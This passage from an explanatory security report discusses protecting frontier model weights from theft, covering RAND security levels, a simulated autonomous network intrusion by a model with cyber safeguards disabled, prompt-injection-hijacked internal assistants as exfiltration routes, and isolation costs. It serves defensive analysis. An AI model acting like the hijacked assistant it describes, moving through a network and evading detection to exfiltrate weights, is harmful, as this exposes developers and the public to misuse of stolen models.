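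These costs complicate RAND's scale, which sorts attackers largely by staff and money. If a model can do for $168 what used to take a skilled team weeks, an attacker with an SL2 budget may be able to mount part of an SL3 operation. The scale would still describe the defences a company needs, but each class of attacker would include more people. However, the scale also covers capabilities that money does not buy, such as a state agency's ability to recruit an employee or tamper with hardware before delivery, and the simulation tested neither.

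#### How much the simulation resembles a theft of weights

The institute tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, which is how a thief would run them. So the results give an idea of what someone could do with stolen weights, but not of what a member of the public could do with GPT-6.2 Astra. One successful theft could therefore make the next one easier.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several other limits. The network had automated defences but no security team watching it. It was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute had intended, although they still had no login details.

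That error makes the test weaker evidence about breaking in from outside but more relevant to a hijacked internal assistant, which also starts inside the network. The institute plans to test the two starting points separately.

The simulation's lack of a security team matters more. A limit on outgoing data works by giving people time to notice, and without defenders the simulation cannot show whether a model would stay hidden for 100 days. GPT-6.2 Astra took less than a day to move through the network in the median run. If it moved as quickly through a real developer's network, defenders would have most of their time to detect it during the slow transfer afterwards.

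#### What criminals were using

Most criminals had much less capable tools. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, but found that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the attackers combined automated hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. A developer with competent basic security should be able to stop most such attacks. After the Zero Energy results, though, the NCSC wrote in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that the change alters the risk for all organisations.

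### How much of this is hypothetical

None of these cases involved an assistant stealing a leading model's weights. Researchers found EchoLeak, and there is no sign that anyone exploited it. Cathedral's agents reached business systems, and Zero Energy is a simulation. Each step in the imagined theft has some evidence behind it, but the chance of the whole sequence could still be small, and nobody has good data to estimate it.

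The LLaMA leak shows that model weights can leak, although a person with legitimate access was probably responsible and no hijacked agent was involved. Companies therefore have reason to spend at least as much effort on insiders and ordinary security flaws as on prompt injection. The protections are largely the same for each threat. A limit on outgoing data, for example, slows down a dishonest engineer, a foreign agency and a hijacked assistant alike, so a company can install one without first deciding which of them is most likely.

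Waiting for better evidence is also riskier with exfiltration than with jailbreaks. A company can learn from the first hundred abusive answers and improve its classifier. It would also learn a lot from the first theft of a dangerous model's weights, but by then the loss would be complete.

### What isolation costs

Researchers need the weights to train new versions, examine how a model behaves internally and fix faults in the software that runs it. Every approval and every blocked connection slows them down, and at the highest security level the company also needs special buildings and hardware that it has to plan years ahead. The Institute for Security and Technology's page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* acknowledges that reaching SL5 while staying productive and competitive is difficult.

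A simple calculation gives the point at which such spending pays:

reduction in the yearly chance of theft = yearly cost of protection ÷ loss from a theft

If stricter isolation costs $300 million a year, including delays to research, and a theft would cost $30 billion, the isolation is worthwhile if it cuts the yearly chance of theft by more than one percentage point. For a model that could do little damage if stolen, the same spending would be wasteful. Much of the loss would fall on people outside the company, so a company that counts only its own losses will spend too little.

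A company may also hesitate to slow its research if its rivals don't slow theirs. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, the RAND report's first author, proposes a national effort to reach the top level. That would spread some of the cost, and requiring every leading developer to reach that level would remove the disadvantage of going first, at least within one country.

Companies can still do a lot before they reach SL5. An agent that schedules meetings doesn't need the weights, so a company loses almost nothing by denying it access to them. A cap on outgoing data interferes mainly with people who move very large files out of the secure systems, and few jobs require that often. Measures that change how researchers work every day are more disruptive, but a company can reserve them for its most dangerous models.

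### When the last barrier fails

The rule of assuming a breach requires a plan for repairing the damage, but a company can repair little once a thief has a full copy of the weights. The rule still applies to every barrier before the last one protecting the weights. A company can assume that an attacker will take over an engineer's laptop, a personnel system or an internal agent, and arrange its network so that each of these breaches is survivable and likely to set off an alarm. Withholding the model from the public is no substitute for these defences, because a thief can steal an unreleased model.

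Even after a complete theft, the developer can reduce some of the harm. The thief still needs a lot of computing power to run a large model, and governments may be able to restrict access to that power. If the stolen model is dangerous mainly because it finds software flaws, the developer can use its own copy to find the same flaws and help companies fix them before the thief exploits them all. This requires the developer to discover the theft and announce it quickly, but a company worried about its reputation may delay the announcement. If the model could help someone build a biological weapon, no similar fix would be available, so the developer of such a model has the most reason to pay for strict isolation.
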